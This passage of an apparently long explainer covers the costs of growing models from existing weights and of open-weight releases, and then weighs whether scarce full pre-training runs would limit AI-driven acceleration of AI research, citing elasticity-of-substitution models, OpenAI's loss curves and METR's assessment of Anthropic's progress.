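| 67 billion, grown | 2.16 billion | 391 billion | 1.5900 |

In the grown model, the first copy processes the prompt and stores the attention data that later tokens need. The second copy uses this data to help generate the answer, so it can skip nearly all of the prompt. If processing prompts accounts for 75% of the serving cost, Hu and colleagues estimate that the grown model costs 6.7% less to serve than the 47-billion-parameter model and 31.6% less than the 63-billion-parameter one. They did not measure serving speeds.

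The loss jumped when Hu and colleagues joined the copies, but it recovered with further training. The grown model's final lead over the 63-billion-parameter model is only 0.0021, which could be chance. It is also unclear how much growing the model helped, because they did not train the same two-part design from scratch. Still, the result shows that a grown model can at least match models trained from scratch when all the compute is counted.

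Growth has the same long-run problem as conversion. When Liew and Kato grew models from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, the grown models did better at first, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually overtook them.

### What open models save other groups

Publishing a model's weights lets other groups use a training run they could not afford. Pre-training the six K2-Horizon models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, which would cost about $14 million at the utilisation and price assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model alone would cost about $1.5 million. A university with $100,000 could instead download that model and continue training it on about 1.5 trillion tokens.

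Along with the final weights, the K2-Horizon team published 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training text are synthetic, so other groups also avoid the cost of generating them.

The checkpoints allow experiments that final weights alone do not. Wang, Ding and colleagues recommend growing a model from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate starts to fall, which developers that publish only their final model do not provide. Researchers can also compare K2-Horizon's dense 32-billion-parameter model with its 36-billion-parameter mixture of experts, which trained on the same text. Pre-training both models would cost about $8 million.

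### What later models inherit

A model made from an existing base usually keeps the base's tokenizer, because the weights that handle the vocabulary correspond to particular tokens. A large vocabulary can take up a large share of a small model's parameters. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model has the same 131,000-token vocabulary as the larger models in its family, and the matrix for that vocabulary has about 400 million parameters. Mistral used the same matrix for input and output to avoid adding another 400 million.

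The K2-Horizon team pre-trained its smallest model separately so it could choose a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens instead of 251,000. This reduced the vocabulary parameters from 770 million to 197 million, in a model whose other layers have 881 million. But the smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens.

The architecture is also hard to change. Pruning, conversion and growth mostly remove or copy existing parts, and the old weights may not be usable with a very different kind of attention.

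A base model also lacks knowledge of events after its training text ends. Continued pre-training can add newer facts, but the developer has to balance learning against forgetting and may have to repeat the work for every model already derived from the base.

Errors in the base can spread in the same way. If the training text contained false claims or insecure code, every model built on the base may start with the same faults. Distillation can pass them on even to a student with a new architecture, because it trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, including the mistakes. Post-training can correct faults the developer knows about, but a fault the developer misses could affect all its products at once.

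### When is a fresh run worth its cost?

Training from scratch makes sense when the developer plans so much further training that starting from the old model would end up giving no advantage. It also makes sense when the developer wants a design that the old weights can't be adapted to, especially if that design is cheaper to serve.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, has 13 billion active parameters, about a third as many as DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the V4-Flash base model beats that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of the company's tests. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation per token as V3.2.

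At the same utilisation and price as before, pre-training V4-Flash would cost about $4 million. If the new model saved $0.20 in serving costs per million tokens, the savings would cover that cost after 20 trillion tokens. A developer that expected to serve only 2 trillion would save $0.4 million, so it should keep the old base unless the new model also brought in more customers.

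## Do scarce full runs slow AI progress?

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If they come to do most of it, ideas and code will arrive much faster, but a full run will still occupy a cluster for months. Forecasters disagree about whether the small number of full runs would then limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods used to build their successors.

A long run doesn't by itself limit the pace of progress. Suppose a developer starts a full run every three months, and research triples compute efficiency each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate. Each run then starts with a training recipe about 1.3 times as efficient as the previous run's. If research went ten times as fast, each recipe would be about 16 times as efficient as the one before, on the same schedule. Each improvement would still have to wait for the next run to start and finish, but that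 wait would delay the gains without lowering the rate of progress.

The number of full runs limits progress if researchers need the results of one run to find improvements for the next. AI systems could then work through the promising ideas in days, but getting evidence from a full run could take months.

### The argument that pre-training resists automation

In *No Second Run*, SII and Xinxu AI (2026) argue that pre-training is much harder for AI systems to improve than post-training. They draw on their experience of training 801-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. A newly formed team trained it on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months, and AI agents did much of the monitoring and debugging.

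Automated research usually repeats a loop of proposing, testing and scoring changes, as architecture search does. This works in post-training, where one trial may take only 10 H100-hours. The argument that it fails in pre-training has four premises:

1. A developer can't repeat a full run.
2. No single score measures how good a base model is.
3. The thing to improve is a whole production system, including the teams that run it.
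4. Small runs can't answer the questions that matter most.

Whether a developer can repeat a run depends on its budget. Training 801-30B-A3B took 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, about 1/46 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At the utilisation and price assumed earlier for V4-Pro, the run would take 170,000 GPU-hours and cost $340,000. OpenAI could buy hundreds of such runs with 1% of its likely R&D compute budget for 2026. The premise that full runs are scarce is more convincing for a leading developer's largest run, which uses much more of its computing capacity.

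The team also started two long pilot runs but stopped them early. Together, these runs used a third as much text as the main run. The scores are averages over the same 22 benchmarks.

| Run | Score after 1 trillion tokens | Score after 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pilot | 47.78 | |
| Revised pilot | 51.96 | 56.48 |
| Main run | 56.83 | 59.94 |

The main run scored slightly higher after 1 trillion tokens than the revised pilot did after 3 trillion. The team had therefore made large improvements without finishing a full run. But the team changed the data and the training settings together, so the scores don't show which changes helped or how much of the gain came from the agents.

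The evidence for the second premise is a comparison of checkpoints before and after a short round of fine-tuning. Between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens, the base model's average score stayed near 61, so training seemed to have stalled, but after fine-tuning the later checkpoint scored 66.8 and the earlier one 65.3. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 for one group of checkpoints and 0.44 for a later group. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

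This is a good reason to distrust base-model scores, but the team's solution took little compute. One pass through the fine-tuning data used about 0.05% as many tokens as the main run, so a developer can get a rough measure of a base model's value many times during a run.

The production system was complicated, with six data pipelines that turned raw text into 1,053 subsets and training software that went through more than 130 versions. In the revised pilot, the router sent far too many tokens to some experts in a few layers, but the average across all layers looked normal. Agents searched the code versions and settings and traced the problem to a change in the penalty for uneven routing, which interacted badly with the optimizer.

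The team cut the penalty to a hundredth of its earlier value, lowered the learning rate and changed the router's optimizer. After 3 trillion tokens, the imbalance in the worst-affected layer was about 5 on the team's measure, compared with more than 14 in the pilot. Even so, the imbalance rose sharply between about 2.2 trillion and 6 trillion tokens into the main run. A proxy run on 1% of the text would probably not have shown this rise, which supports the fourth premise.

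SII and Xinxu AI conclude that recursive self-improvement can continue in pre-training if developers divide the work into smaller loops. Agents can debug software, trace strange outputs to faulty data, and build better text classifiers without repeating the full training run. Judging a complete training recipe still takes long runs, so developers can do it only a few times per project.

The agents helped the team finish five difficult diagnoses in about a month. The team says such work can take months without agents, but it had no comparison group. People chose which data problems to investigate first and approved the fixes. The project is a useful example of AI speeding up the work around a training run, but it can't show how fast progress would be if AI did all the research.

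### How far can labour replace compute?

Economists treat labour (from people or AI systems) and compute for experiments as the two main inputs to research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per unit of labour. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

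A common formula for research output is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is labour and K is compute for experiments, each relative to its present level. Each input has a weight of one half. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L × K), a special case known as Cobb–Douglas.

The table shows how many times faster research becomes when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
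|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.2, ten times the labour makes research only 19% faster, and adding more hardly helps. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase makes research more than four times as fast, and it keeps getting faster as labour grows. An elasticity of 0.8 also implies a limit, but the limit is so high that AI could greatly speed up research long before reaching it.

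Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in the baseline version of their model, but complements in the "frontier experiments" version, which accounts for the size of the leading AI models.

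The disagreement comes from different views of how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company's research compute and its largest model both grow a hundredfold. The company can run a hundred times as many experiments if small ones are still as useful, but no more than before if each has to be nearly as large as the main model.

This changes how to interpret the companies' spending. Arithmetic became much cheaper over the decade, so a company that bought more of it per researcher seemed to be replacing labour with a cheaper input. But near-full-size experiments became more expensive as models grew, so a company that kept paying for them seemed to need them no matter how many researchers it had.

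It is hard to choose between these interpretations with data from four companies, especially when their staff, compute and models were all growing. The data also end before AI systems did much of the research. The elasticity could differ when labour is ten times as abundant, because researchers with little compute per person have more reason to find ways around the shortage.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an economic model that separates more kinds of compute. It treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the resulting models each as a possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only when AI labour can replace human labour. It explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so a prediction of rapid progress from its model would hold only if neither shortage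 became severe.

### Do researchers need large experiments?

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that small experiments may be enough. The GPU-hours for one run of GPT-4.5's size would be enough for about 640,000 of Hugging Face's standard ablations. AI researchers could also get more from each experiment by checking the code more carefully, choosing better tests and stopping hopeless runs sooner. How much this helps depends on how reliable proxy runs are. They predict loss well but are less reliable for choosing between similar recipes.

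Another reply is that better methods make full runs cheaper. But this allows more large experiments only if developers keep training models of the same quality, and so far they have mostly used the savings to train better ones.

A third possible reply comes from recent history. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while OpenAI's stock of chips grew about fourfold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. If progress depended on near-full-size experiments, it should have slowed as they took up a larger share of the available chips, but there is little sign that it did.

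This evidence is weaker than it seems, because useful experiments may only need to be a fixed fraction of the size of a full run. A developer that increases its budget from $1 million to $100 million per model can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the full size for half the cost of the main run. Progress would continue as long as compute for experiments grew along with the models, but compute would not keep up if AI labour suddenly increased tenfold.

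Some improvements also become more valuable with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower, better loss of 2.5. Someone who tested only small models would have greatly underestimated the transformer's benefit at larger scale.

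The small test would still have shown which option was better, since an eightfold advantage is hard to miss. Small experiments are more misleading when a new design looks no better, or even worse, until the models are large. Some advantages, though, seemed to stay constant with scale, including that of Adam over SGD, a simpler optimizer, and that of a modern transformer over an older version.

If much of the benefit of new algorithms appears only as training compute grows, progress would slow when compute stopped growing, even if AI researchers could identify the best algorithms from small tests.

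### OpenAI's losses fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's published losses are the best public record of how its pre-training has improved. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted those losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then, the loss fell by 0.022 a year. Afterwards, it fell by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

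The difference in pace is large enough to change forecasts. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68–0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate but almost three years at the earlier one.

The losses fell unevenly, though. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At the fitted rate for the earlier period, that drop of 0.08 would have taken more than three and a half years. Losses tend to fall in steps when new base models arrive, so a few well-timed models can greatly affect the slope. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but accepts is possible.

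The chart also doesn't separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods. If OpenAI just used far more compute in 2026, the fall in loss would be weak evidence of how quickly researchers were finding improvements.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's appeared. Like OpenAI's, it shows losses falling over time. The values of the two curves are not directly comparable, and both leave out the effect of reinforcement learning.

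That omission matters for the bottleneck argument, because capabilities can rise even when pre-training barely improves. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Overall progress seems to have sped up while OpenAI was making little progress in pre-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers had found another way to improve their models, so a shortage of successful full runs did not stop progress.

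Epoch AI did not find the acceleration on an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning may not have focused on this kind of work. Post-training may replace better pre-training more easily for some tasks than for others.

Ivanov's study of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how much progress depends on pre-training. Capabilities at a fixed base-model loss improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, so progress would slow by at most half if loss stopped falling. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies. Post-training gains might also run out sooner if base models stopped improving.

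### Did OpenAI release two years of stored-up research?

The acceleration in OpenAI's losses may have come from older research all entering a successful full run at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls this "the null hypothesis to beat". After having trouble scaling up pre-training, OpenAI combined about two years of research in Spud, the base model for GPT-5.5. Spud arrived in March 2026, close to the date of the bend in METR's chart.

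gw adds that OpenAI had meanwhile built up far more chips than its earlier pre-training used. Once it had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements in a series of larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large run of three to four months.

This explanation fits the size of the fall quite well. GPT-4's loss was 0.91 in March 2023, and OpenAI had a model at about 0.76 by November 2026. The loss therefore fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, though a change of tokenizer after GPT-4 makes this approximate. That is only about twice METR's rate for the earlier period. Steady research could produce this pattern if its results stayed out of the main models for two years and then appeared within a few months.

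The details fit less well. According to thezvi, losses began to improve with GPT-5.3, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 only roughly matched GPT-4.5. The record losses came later. gw's series of larger runs could explain those records, but so could faster research in 2026.

If the loss has been falling quickly because OpenAI had a backlog of old ideas and spare chips, the fall should slow once it has used them. If AI has made research permanently faster, the loss should keep falling quickly through several more base models. OpenAI could provide a stronger test by publishing the training compute for each model, which would show how much of the fall came from better methods.

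If gw is right, the episode is evidence that full runs can delay progress. Researchers had already found useful improvements, but customers had to wait for a successful run that combined them. The later burst of progress made up for at least part of the delay.

According to Lorica, OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a similar burst of basic advances in pre-training could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

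### Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace

The evidence for faster research is more direct at Anthropic, though outsiders can't see most of it. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They reviewed data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

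Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

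These conclusions are hard to check. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimates also mainly concern tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work may have been slower.

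One reinterpretation of the public data would give AI assistance a smaller role. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that the scores also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, a model from a new family, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. If the new model family produced the jump, progress would not keep its apparent pace without another such jump.

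The other reinterpretation is that Anthropic benefited late from reinforcement learning for reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the pace of progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic had a similar doubling in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, when it scaled up this kind of reinforcement learning. METR also thinks that AI was not the only cause in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about why progress stayed fast in 2026. Most of the evidence that could settle this is redacted.

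The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

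### What a doubling implies about bottlenecks

Cotra argues that if AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. The first step in her argument is that capabilities depend on training compute as well as efficiency. If the two normally contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because (1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, she uses a range of two to three.

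Second, finding those improvements takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function that weights the two equally, so when compute for experiments is fixed, research speed is proportional to the square root of labour. Making research two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find, so she guesses that the figure is now about ten. Anthropic employees' informal estimates average around twelve, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

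Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the acceleration rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, even unlimited labour could make research only 19% faster.

The evidence still allows very different limits in the future. Suppose AI has multiplied labour by ten and compute for experiments has stayed on its old path. The formula above then gives an elasticity of about 0.56 if research has become twice as fast, and about 0.93 if it has become three times as fast.

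| Research speed with 10 times the labour | Implied elasticity | Highest possible speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.56 | 2.4 times |
| 3 times | 0.93 | About 10,000 times |

In the first case, the shortage of compute would soon stop research from getting faster, while in the second there would be no practical limit. METR's estimate is too uncertain to tell these cases apart, and the elasticity may change as labour grows. Davidson also considers a later compute bottleneck plausible.

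The evidence against bottlenecks would be weaker if compute for experiments had also grown faster than before. Davidson assumes that only labour accelerated. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether R&D compute accelerated, because R&D compute also includes experiments.

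Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

To double the pace of progress with labour alone, a company needs 3.5 times as much labour. If it increases labour and compute together, it needs only twice as much of each. After accounting for Anthropic's extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This conclusion depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic added beyond its earlier trend, and the company could help by publishing that figure.

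Davidson also leaves open how much progress depends on algorithms that work only at larger scales. A year of faster research isn't enough to tell, because training compute kept growing throughout. A harder test would be to multiply labour while the largest runs stayed the same size. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is some evidence that progress could continue, but only for about the next year.

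Davidson therefore sees the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Even without that continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.
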